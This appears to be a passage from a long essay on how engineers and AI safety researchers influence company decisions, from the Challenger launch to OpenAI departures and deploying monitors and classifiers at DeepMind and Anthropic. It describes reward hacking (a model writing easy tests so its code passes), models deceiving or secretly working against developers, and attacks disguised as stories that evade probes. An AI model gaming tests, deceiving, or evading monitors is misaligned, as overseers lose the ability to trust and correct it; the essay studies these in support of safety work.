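The best-known case of engineers losing such an argument is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings between the booster sections too stiff to seal the joints quickly. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had escaped past a first seal and left more soot than on any other flight.

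Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected. They doubted the connection with cold because gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers who knew the joints best, argued again for waiting, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds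 into its flight the next day, killing all seven people on board.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, puts much of the blame on the engineers' charts. The engineers sent NASA 13 charts, none of which showed damage against temperature for every flight. They left out the flights with no damage, which were just as informative. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made the full comparison in its 1986 report. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had some damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. NASA's managers would have found the full comparison much harder to dismiss than a comparison of two flights.

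In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two others rejected Tufte's criticism. They objected that Tufte's chart used temperatures that the engineers did not have that night, mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and tracked the wrong kind of damage. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the point about missing data is strong. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and a clearer chart might have needed more time as well as more skill.

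In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan begins her explanation years before the launch. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers at Thiokol and NASA studied the damage, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. After several safe returns, they came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan calls this "normalisation of deviance", meaning that a group gradually accepts as normal what its own standards originally forbade. The Thiokol engineers had taken part in this, so when they argued against launching, they were also arguing against their company's earlier analyses.

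NASA also expected engineers to support their concerns with numbers. Boisjoly could describe the black soot from the coldest flight, but when asked to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the usual procedures and standards of evidence, by which the engineers had a weak case, and did not knowingly risk the lives of the seven crew members.

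I would be too simple to choose one of these readings and throw the other away.

The engineers had already persuaded Lund, their own vice-president, and Hardy had said that NASA would respect Thiokol's advice. The engineers lost when managers above them reopened the question and settled it without them. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Better charts might have helped Lund to hold his position, and Vaughan explains why everyone in the discussion expected the kind of charts the engineers could not produce, but neither explanation gives enough weight to who made the final decision.

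The burden of proof also mattered. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night it was trying to prove that the flight would fail. Under the normal rule, the engineers' uncertainty would have been a reason to wait. Earlier that day, NASA had called off a launch attempt because of a jammed hatch handle and then strong crosswinds. Its managers could accept a delay when an agreed limit required one, but they were much less willing to accept a new limit that was proposed the night before a launch and based on evidence they found weak.

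### How far this applies to AI researchers

Researchers at frontier AI companies have several advantages over the ethics workers. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were volunteers, and Ali and colleagues describe staff who had to approach product teams from outside. A safety researcher at a lab often has the same training as the people who build its models, and may report to someone like Shah, whom senior leaders already trust. Such researchers are also scarce and highly paid, which gives them some bargaining power and makes it easier to find another job if they upset someone. They should therefore get a better hearing than an ethics specialist did in 2019.

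At Thiokol, however, managers decided without Boisjoly and Thompson, even though few people anywhere understood the booster joints as well as they did. Experts who are hard to replace can harm a company that ignores them by leaving or refusing the next job, but that harm usually comes later, so the threat has little force the night before a launch.

The findings about deadlines probably apply best to safety researchers at AI labs, since Shah's team faces similar limits when it asks for more time to test a model. The evidence about missing technical knowledge applies less well, since these researchers specialize in what they test.

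NASA is a more distant comparison because its engineers could chill an O-ring and measure how slowly it regained its shape, whereas a test for deception in an AI model may give a result that experts interpret in opposite ways. Challenger is also famous because it ended in disaster, and people rarely write about launches that engineers managed to postpone, so this one case cannot show how often technical advice fails.

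The labs may still face the danger Vaughan describes. If a company finds a worrying behaviour in a model, trains most of it away and releases the model without harm, its staff may worry less when they see the behaviour again. This would apply to safety researchers too. They would have helped to write the earlier assessments, as Thiokol's engineers had, and would have to explain why a fault they accepted in the last model should stop the release of the next one.

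## Persuading colleagues and advising decision-makers

Researchers who join AI companies usually hope to change minds long before a launch, rather than object at the last minute. Some try to spread concern among their colleagues so that the whole company becomes more careful. Others try to become someone senior leaders ask for advice.

Barnes said the track record of spreading concern "looks pretty bad." The two best-known groups of safety-minded people to leave a lab both left OpenAI, in 2020–21 and 2024, and several of them have since explained what went wrong.

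### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until December 2020. He helped build GPT-3, the language model behind the company's first commercial product. When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure, it acknowledged that he and Ilya Sutskever had together set the direction of its research. A forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, lists ten colleagues who left around the same time, including Christopher Olah. Most of them later joined Anthropic.

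In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his group at OpenAI had noticed that models got better at all kinds of mental tasks with more data and computing power. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed. The group concluded that such an important technology had to be built with great care, but didn't feel that the leaders were taking this seriously. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei led the GPT-3 project, but people at the top still made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said he left because he had stopped trusting the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements.

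If this account is right, the group probably didn't fail for lack of skill. Its members were senior, OpenAI trusted them with its most important research, and several went on to build a very successful company. OpenAI's leaders accepted the group's reasons for building larger models but apparently gave much less weight to its reasons for caution.

But Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, so he has a reason to remember the split as a matter of principle. In 2020 he told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AI, and Altman said that OpenAI's focus on safety research had never been stronger. Neither mentioned a dispute, probably out of politeness, so farewell statements are a poor guide to why people leave.

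Amodei came to think that persuasion was the wrong approach. "Don't argue with someone else's vision," NDTV quotes him as saying. According to Business Today (2026), he again asked in June 2026 why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust, and said that each side should do its own thing. This advice is harder to follow for researchers who can't raise the money to start a lab.

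Once Amodei was running Anthropic, he no longer had to persuade a chief executive. He says the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial costs. He also argues that leaving OpenAI helped people who were still trying to persuade their own employers. When Anthropic published its scaling policy, he says, it "gave those people permission" to argue for something similar. That seems plausible, since a manager will more readily copy a competitor than go first. But the departures also took about ten such people out of OpenAI and gave it a strong new competitor, so it is hard to say whether they made the industry more careful overall.

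### The promise of computing power

For a while, the researchers who had stayed at OpenAI seemed to be doing well. In July 2023, the company announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever, who was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to help.

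In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. That summer, the promise would have looked like a clear success for persuasion from within.

The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion, however. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It was promising 20 units over four years, or an average of five a year. If it then bought another 300 units, those 20 would be only 5 per cent of the total. One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) also said the company never told the team how it would spread the computing power over the four years. It might have meant 1 or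 2 per cent for the first three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 without breaking its promise.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent. It had to rely on the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. When Amodei left in 2020, Altman had called safety a key part of Murati's new role. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

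Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which makes the main claim hard to doubt.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power started. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and gave him the news. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part. He lost his board seat and never returned to work at the company. Five sources said the shortage became worse after this. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough "political capital" to win its share of computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the beginning.

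If the five are right, the team had influence through Sutskever and lost much of it when he fell out with Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever had used his formal authority to remove Altman, and when that failed he lost his informal influence too. If the other source is right, the situation was worse, because even a co-founder with a board seat could not get the company to keep its public promise. In either case, a more specific promise would have helped, because the team could have pointed to a schedule regardless of who was on good terms with Altman.

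When Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company was putting too little of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. OpenAI moved the team's remaining 25 or so members to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were willing to delay releasing models that had not met their safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. They also wanted to prioritize testing the models they were building over theoretical work on future ones.

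Breaking up a safety team need not be a setback, because researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find it easier to get a safeguard into it. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, noted that OpenAI had moved its safety team's researchers into its wider research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. But once a team is gone, nobody has the job of requesting computing power for its work.

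Rosie Campbell's experience is one reason for the scepticism. She worked on OpenAI's preparations for the risks of very advanced AI and testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products. At the end of 2024 she learned that her team was closing too. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and they had reason to choose someone whose experience helped their case.

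### What departures can show

These cases show some of the ways persuasion fails, but they give very little evidence of how often it fails. A well-known researcher's resignation makes the news, while a researcher who talks a colleague into running another test has no reason to announce it and may not be allowed to. Many failures also go unreported. Some people stop arguing and stay at the company. In 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and criticised it risked losing the shares they had earned, under agreements that Altman later called embarrassing and promised to change.

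People also leave for different reasons. Sutskever and Leike ran the same team and left in the same week, but Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever's statement seemed to suggest he was not leaving over safety. He may have been discreet, or wanted to do something else after six months away from the office. Leike explained why he left, but counting Sutskever as another person who failed to persuade OpenAI would be a guess.

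It can also take years to see whether an argument has worked. In 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models were showing signs of misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. He added that the company had "shifted a lot of compute". TheZvi, who quoted the remarks, thinks the models' behaviour was perhaps the main reason for the change. Earlier warnings from staff may have helped OpenAI's leaders recognise the problem sooner, but the leaders might have reacted the same way without them.

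Barnes's verdict still looks about right for OpenAI up to 2024. The people who left in 2020 and 2024 included a vice-president of research, a chief scientist and a head of alignment, and they could not get the company to be as careful as they wanted. A junior researcher trying to do the same through lunch conversations would probably find it harder. These departures are weaker evidence about other labs, and about smaller requests that require the company to give up less.

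### Becoming a trusted adviser

Nanda recommends a narrower approach. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers often overlook how much they could achieve as neutral technical advisers whom key decision-makers trust. Such advisers know the subject thoroughly and take safety seriously, but don't come across as ideological.

The researcher starts by finding out who actually makes the decisions they care about. They then need a reputation for being competent and thoughtful, which comes largely from doing good work and being right about things others can check. Over time, the decision-makers start asking for the researcher's opinion. This matters because an executive who asks has usually not decided yet, whereas a researcher who offers advice unasked may be arguing against a settled decision.

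An adviser also has to be willing to say that a danger is small. Nanda thinks people who worry about AI sometimes feel they must make everything sound dangerous or nobody will listen. He wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering and to describe somewhat worrying results as somewhat worrying, so that people will listen when something is seriously wrong. He also disagrees that an adviser can simply tell the company to do the safer thing. A complicated model can be made safer in many ways, and executives need to know which are worth the effort.

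Nanda applies some of this restraint to himself. He refuses to say in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or when he expects AI to match people at most tasks. He worries that listeners would give his numbers too much weight, since being good at interpretability doesn't make him good at forecasting. He also thinks safety researchers should be wary of anything that would ruin their credibility if very advanced AI takes more than five years to arrive. An adviser who keeps to what they know will make fewer embarrassing mistakes, but an executive deciding whether to delay a model may badly want the kind of forecasts Nanda withholds.

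Nanda's example of a successful adviser is his manager, Rohin Shah. Nanda is well placed to judge Shah's influence because they work closely together, but people seldom criticise their manager in a public interview. He also doesn't describe a decision that would have gone differently without Shah. In his own account of his advisory role, Shah explains how his advice could matter but doesn't show how often it does.

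The evidence for Shah's influence comes mainly from Shah and a close colleague, partly because an adviser's influence is hard to see from outside. If an adviser persuades a vice-president to delay a model for more tests, outsiders see only the release date. An adviser who publicly took credit for the delay might not be asked again. A senior Google executive's account of a costly decision they changed on Shah's advice would be much better evidence than more praise from his team.

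The approach also depends on leaders who want accurate advice. Amodei had the technical reputation and senior position that Nanda recommends, but by his own account these were not enough, because he did not trust the people he was advising. Nanda seems to trust the leaders at DeepMind more, and the two men's advice may differ mainly because they worked under different leaders.

### Why restraint makes a warning informative

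A calculation shows why an executive might ignore an adviser who objects to nearly everything. If a company considered 2,000 launches and 5 per cent of them were dangerous, there would be 100 dangerous launches. No lab launches that many models, but the large number keeps the sums simple.

Suppose an adviser, Ana, reviews 2,000 launches, of which 100 are dangerous. She objects to all the dangerous launches and to 90 per cent of the safe ones, which makes 1,710 false alarms. Only 100 of her 1,810 objections concern dangerous launches, so an objection from her raises the chance that a launch is dangerous from the 5 per cent an executive would have guessed without her to about 5.5 per cent.

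Ben objects to only 80 of the dangerous launches, but he also objects to only 95 (5 per cent) of the safe ones. Of the 175 launches he objects to, 80 are dangerous, so when he objects, the chance that a launch is dangerous rises to about 46 per cent.

The difference comes from how much more often each of them objects to a dangerous launch than to a safe one. Ben is 16 times as likely to object if the launch is dangerous (80 per cent versus 5 per cent), while Ana is only 1.1 times as likely (100 per cent versus 90 per cent). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the original odds by this ratio. The odds of danger start at 1 to 19, and Ben's objection raises them to 16 to 19, which is the same 46 per cent.

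Suppose the executive thinks a dangerous launch would be ten times as bad as a delay, and that a delay would remove the danger. Delaying is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, so the executive will always follow Ben's advice and always overrule Ana. Although Ana spotted every dangerous launch, she prevented none of them, whereas Ben prevented 80.

Ana has to get better at telling dangerous launches from safe ones, because objecting less often wouldn't by itself make her warnings more reliable. If she dropped half of her objections at random, she would object to 905 launches, of which still only 50, or 5.5 per cent, would be dangerous. The best argument for having a technical person in the role is that someone who understands the tests can tell a real warning from a fault in the experiment.

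Ben's restraint also means that he says nothing about 20 dangerous launches, or about 1.1 per cent of the 1,825 he lets pass. An executive worried about a failed product can accept that risk. But if a dangerous launch would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the executive should wait even when Ben is silent, because a 1.1 per cent chance of that harm outweighs the delay. Ana would be more useful in that case, since all 190 launches she accepts are safe.

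Ben could reduce the problem by saying how worried he is about each launch instead of only yes or no. This is closer to what Nanda recommends. The executive could then ask for another week of tests if the worry is slight, or a long delay if it is serious.

In practice, nobody knows an adviser's error rates. If the company delays a launch because Ben objected and then fixes the model, it may never learn whether the original version would have done harm. Dangerous launches may also be too rare for anyone to build a record. Executives have to judge Ben on smaller matters, such as whether he correctly predicted a test result, and they may also be swayed by whether he is pleasant to work with.

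### What the role costs

Advising takes time away from research, and a researcher who stops doing experiments may gradually lose the knowledge that made people ask for their opinion. A safety team needs only a few advisers, which limits the total research time lost, but those few are often its most experienced researchers.

Advisers will also feel pressure to soften their warnings. An executive can stop consulting an adviser at any time, so an adviser who objects risks losing trust that took years to earn. Advisers may hold back to save their influence for a more important case, and then hold back again when that case comes.

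Suppose Ben starts to do this. He now objects to 40 of the 100 dangerous launches and to only 1 per cent of the safe ones, or 19. When he objects, the chance of danger is 68 per cent, so executives find him even more reliable than before. But he now misses 60 dangerous launches instead of 20. If people judge him by how often his warnings are justified, he will seem to be improving, so someone also has to check the launches he did not object to.

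Every route has this problem, because people may soon stop listening to a researcher who always warns of the worst. But a company can make it easier for advisers to give honest warnings. It can ask them to write down their views before they hear what the executives want, and keep a record. That would make it harder for advisers to pretend later that they had never been worried, or for executives to claim that nobody had warned them.

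A researcher may also come to share the company's outlook without noticing. They spend most of the day with people who believe the company should build the next model, and they may come to like and respect them. They may also own shares that will gain value if the company succeeds. After a few years, they may accept risks that once alarmed them, as Thiokol's engineers did. This is harder to guard against than softening a warning, because a researcher who softens a warning still knows what they think.

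Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he finds it a bit hard to keep a very different view from the people around him, and that it takes active effort. He advised people who are no better at this than he is to avoid labs with less interest in safety. He also thinks that those who do join one should be able to treat their colleagues as people they happen to disagree with, without gritting their teeth every day. This would make them better diplomats and less likely to burn out, but it might also make it easier for them to come to share their colleagues' views.

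This worry has decent replies. Influence can run in both directions, and a researcher on a large safety team spends much of the day with people who share their concerns. Researchers can also keep friends outside the company and ask to be told if their own views seem to be shifting for bad reasons. Sometimes they should change their minds, because they see experiments that outsiders don't and may learn that a danger is smaller than they thought.

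When a researcher's views change after joining a company, outsiders may not be able to tell whether they learned something or just got used to the company. The researcher can make this easier to judge by writing down, before they join, which test results would make them oppose a launch. If they later accept a launch despite one of those results, they should be able to name the evidence that changed their mind. If they can only say that their colleagues are sensible and don't seem worried, they have probably taken on the company's view.

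## Building safety measures that get into products

Besides advising executives, who may take years to ask the right question, a researcher can give the company something it can use straight away, such as a filter, a monitor or better training data. The company then has to accept the measure into the systems that train or serve a real product, which engineers call "landing" it, and plenty of good safety research never gets that far.

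Neel Nanda learned some of what determines whether a safety measure gets into a product when DeepMind set up a team, run by his colleague Arthur Conmy, to turn interpretability research into tools for its products. In mid-2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the people who choose what goes into a frontier model care about whether a measure works, how much it harms the rest of the product, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install.

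### The four tests

A safety measure can fail to work simply because the company doesn't think the problem matters yet. Outside researchers used to find one jailbreak after another (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), and some concluded that the companies were bad at controlling their models. Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind had not tried to stop jailbreaks because it thought its models were too weak to help anyone do serious harm. By December 2025 the models were stronger, DeepMind was trying to stop jailbreaks, and Shah said his team would definitely use research on how to defend against them.

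Nanda thinks academics often don't check safety measures for side effects. A monitor that spots people planning a cybercrime is no use to a product team if it also keeps interrupting ordinary users.

The running costs of safety measures vary widely. Adding a few examples to a model's training data costs almost nothing. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that having a second model of similar capability read everything could double the bill.

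Some safety measures work in experiments but have drawbacks that could keep them out of products. MONA, a training method from Shah's team, addresses a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a model that has to write software and the tests for it might write very easy tests, then code that passes them. MONA grades the tests and the code separately, so the model gains nothing from making the tests easy. It works in experiments with existing language models, but it can also stop a model from learning clever plans that its grader doesn't understand, and it needs many more human judgements. In December 2025, Shah said only that companies might plausibly use it soon.

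### How many teams have to agree

People often forget how much work it takes to install a safety measure in a product. Nanda explains this with a variation on Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened its internal representation of the bridge. If DeepMind found Gemini's concept of being ethical and strengthened that instead, to make a "Golden Rule Gemini", the extra computation would be a tiny fraction of what the model already does. But someone would have to add it to the complicated, heavily optimised code that runs Gemini, and the other teams that rely on that code would have to check the change.

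A filter that reads only the text going into or out of a model avoids most of this. Nanda says it is a fair bit easier to install and generally meets less resistance. Changing the model's basic design, or architecture, would be far harder because it would involve the people who serve the model, the people who pretrain it and basically everyone else. Shah adds that a measure made of simple parts can still be awkward if it connects systems that belong to different teams, for example by reading a model's internal activity and also changing the software around the model.

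The number of teams matters because any one of them can block a measure. Suppose each team has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and decides independently. A filter that needs the consent of two teams has an 81 per cent chance of approval, while a change that needs ten has about a 35 per cent chance. If a very persuasive researcher raised every team's chance of agreeing to 95 per cent, the ten-team change would still have only a 60 per cent chance. Redesigning the measure to need only two teams' consent would help more.

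In practice, teams don't decide independently. Several may follow the same respected engineer, and a manager can overrule a team that objects. Still, a researcher can often use technical skill to avoid a difficult negotiation, by building something that fewer people have to approve.

### A monitor for a billion requests

The monitor from the earlier example reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deceit. Suppose the product handles a billion harmless requests a day, plus another 10,000 on which the model tries to deceive someone. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of the deceptions and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, its results would look excellent in a paper.

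In the product, the monitor would flag 9,000 deceptions and a million harmless requests every day, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the company withheld every flagged answer, a million harmless requests would fail each day. If people checked the flags instead, at two minutes each, the company would need about 4,200 of them working eight-hour days. Even a product manager who cares a great deal about deception could refuse to use the monitor for these reasons.

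The researcher can cut the false alarms by adding a slower, more accurate model that reads only what the monitor has flagged. If this second model clears 99 per cent of the harmless requests and mistakenly clears 10 per cent of the deceptions, 10,000 false alarms and 8,100 real deceptions remain each day, which about 75 people could check. It reads only about one request in a thousand, so it adds little to the running cost. The company can now afford to use the monitor, though it misses another 900 deceptions a day.

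The engineers who run the product may still say they have no time to build the safety measure. So the researcher writes and tests the code, then sends them a pull request, a finished change they can review and accept.

The product manager may accept that the monitor is accurate, cheap to run and ready, and still see no reason to risk breaking anything to guard against a danger that may be years away. So the researcher looks for a team that could use the monitor now. Perhaps customers of the company's coding product complain that the model marks bugs as fixed when it has only changed the tests. If the monitor catches that too, the coding team has its own reason to want it and will argue for it in meetings the researcher doesn't attend.

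Nanda recommends looking for this kind of common ground even if the other team's goals have little to do with safety. He would like people at every lab to monitor models' reasoning for reward hacking, partly because customers already dislike reward hacking and partly because labs could later use the same monitor to detect worse behaviour. Once the monitor is running, the company has data on how well it works and engineers can work on making it cheaper to run. Adding a check for something more dangerous is then a small change to a system people already use.

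The coding team, however, will want the monitor to catch what its customers complain about, and may lose interest in rarer and more serious kinds of deception. The monitor also makes the product better, which helps the company sell it. Nanda doesn't mind that, because he argues that safety work is meant to get models to do what people want, so good safety work will usually be commercially useful. He would judge the work by whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. That seems right for a monitor that catches deception, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the company should stop building more capable models, because a more reliable product also helps pay for the next model.

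### Two measures that reached products

DeepMind has since installed a monitor similar to the cybercrime one Nanda used as an example. About six months after his interview, Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, Shah and Conmy, described how they developed it. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations as it processes a request. Gemini does those calculations anyway, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model as the monitor. Unlike Golden Rule Gemini, the probe doesn't change the calculations.

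Attacks are very rare in ordinary traffic, so when Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for raising an alarm, they counted a false alarm on a normal request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave much less weight to false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions, which can look very similar to attacks.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. People can give Gemini an entire codebase with a harmful request somewhere inside it. One existing probe design, trained on short prompts, missed 88 per cent of the attacks in very long ones. Another caught them all, but also flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The team eventually designed a probe that trained only on short prompts but also worked on long ones, missing 3 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagging just over 1 per cent of the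 harmless prompts.

This work helped DeepMind put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, but the probes are far from foolproof. When another AI disguised attacks as parts of a story, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 42 per cent of them.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its defence against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic later acknowledged that an improved version still added 23.7 per cent to the computing power required and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic nevertheless deployed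 the classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper on how the labs screen their traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues then rebuilt the system so that a probe needing little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The new version flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. For a product with a billion harmless requests a day, this would mean 500,000 mistaken refusals instead of 3.8 million. *Exstill* reports that the new version uses about 1 per cent extra computing power. One of the researchers was Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI after his team there struggled to get enough chips.

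OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select what its slower safety model checks, and sometimes runs the slower model in the background so that users don't have to wait. But a background check may find a harmful answer only after the user has read it.

The companies reported both successes. Researchers are also more likely to publish a paper about a monitor that reached a product than about one that another team turned down, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such work succeeds. Both systems also deal with users who want to do harm, a problem the companies already wanted to solve.

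OpenAI has installed a monitor for a model's own bad behaviour on a large scale, even though such a measure might seem harder to justify. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' versions of the model used tools, "with significant compute cost". Leaders will evidently pay for an expensive measure if they think the problem is serious. Researchers can reduce the cost of a monitor, but others decide what cost is acceptable.

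### Why a company may seem not to care

In the interview Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah explained more fully why even safety measures that need few resources can be hard to install. DeepMind has to produce a single model that meets all of the hundred or so requirements, from answering quickly to speaking many languages, and a change that improves one may damage another that nobody thought to check. A dataset that makes the model safer sometimes makes it worse at something unrelated, and then DeepMind can't use it.

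Filters outside the model are easier to update because updating them doesn't change the model's weights, and engineers can target them at particular prompts or problems. But filters can't fix everything. Shah says DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, out of the many that would help.

Shah thinks DeepMind does care about safety, noting that it funded a team working on the risks of very advanced AI long before it needed to. Even so, he advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic. People who worry about AI often treat the companies as opponents and so look for ways to pressure them. Someone who expects apathy will instead explain exactly what a company should do and show that this won't compromise its other requirements. Shah also wants researchers to try the simplest method properly before inventing a new one, although academia tends to reward new methods.

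His own team increasingly needs people with the same attitude, who want to "do the obvious thing and land it".

Shah's advice is useful to anyone who wants a company to adopt a particular filter, but the number of improvements a company can make at once depends partly on how many engineers it assigns to them and how soon it wants to launch. In earlier studies, product managers similarly left ethics workers too little time. Anthropic raised its limit on safety improvements in late 2026 when it moved staff to safety work. Researchers can work out how to get one more measure through within such a limit, but to raise it they have to persuade the leaders who set it.

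### Ten worried people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, imagined a company that gives safety staff far less help than DeepMind does. The company is in a great rush, and its leaders occasionally talk about the risks of AI. Ten employees take seriously the possibility that a model might secretly work against the company, but the leaders don't. Shlegeris thinks this situation is quite likely to arise somewhere if very powerful AI arrives soon, and that too much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

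The ten can't make the company slow down. But like many start-ups, it lets people go ahead with things if they do the work themselves. As long as the company finds it easier to put up with the ten than to fire them, they can add safety measures.

The measures have to use little computing power and create very little work for other people, because the company will remove anything that gets in another team's way. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A measure can be complicated if the ten can handle all the complications themselves. Within these limits, they could collect evidence of danger to win more support, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape or cause serious damage, and try to train a model they would be more comfortable relying on. Sympathetic researchers elsewhere, who would far outnumber them, could develop techniques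 for them to install.

In the discussion below *Ten people on the inside*, Shah objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. Even asking another team for information takes up some of its time. He said a likely exception was monitoring the company's internal use of its models after the fact, since nobody has to wait for the result. That would be easier still if the company also learned something it wanted to know from the same analysis. Someone suggested in reply that he was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, whereas the ten people would mostly work on a company's internal systems.

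Shah also thought 3 per cent of the computing power was too generous. Ten researchers would be 1 per cent of a research staff of about 1,000, and he expected them to get less than their share because the company would value their work less. He guessed they would get 0.3 per cent, though he thought they could do useful work with that. Another commenter thought 3 per cent would probably be more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team.

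A further reply listed reasons why even measures that take little effort might fail. If the company restricted information to individual teams, the ten could not check risky projects themselves and would have to find someone on each team to do it. The company might decide that people who worry about misalignment keep causing problems, and stop hiring them. Or AI might automate so much of the work that a handful of trusted people could run the most important project in secret. Leaders might choose such secrecy to prevent leaks, or because they wanted to seize power.

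Shah doubted that companies create silos on purpose. He thought information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and he was willing to bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree. If he is right, the ten should expect this problem almost anywhere, but they can reduce it by making friends on other teams. A hiring ban would hurt them more slowly, as people left and nobody replaced them. A secret project would be much worse, because the ten cannot monitor a system they don't know about.

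### How far good engineering can go

Installing a safety measure takes some organisational skill, though less than becoming an executive's trusted adviser. Somebody has to find out who owns the code, learn their concerns and avoid asking them for a favour the week before a launch. At DeepMind, a few people can do this for a whole team while everyone else works on reducing false alarms. Even Barnes makes an exception for this kind of work.

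The ten in *Ten people on the inside* would have nobody like Shah to speak for them, so they would need to be better at politics. One reply in the discussion accepted that at least some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", and called this unusual among people who work on AI safety. Others, including Shah, doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would achieve much.

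Even at a sympathetic company, a researcher can't impose a six-month pause by submitting code. A good safety measure may make a release more likely. If a filter reliably stops people from getting help with biological weapons, the company has one less reason to hold the model back. This is a good result if biological weapons were the main danger. But a researcher who built the filter and thinks the model is also dangerous in ways it can't fix may have helped the company release the model sooner.

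The people who install a monitor may also have little say over the model it watches. When OpenAI announced its wider monitoring of Astra, it also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring team can improve its own software, but it may not get to choose how the company trains the next model or whether to release one that is even harder to monitor.

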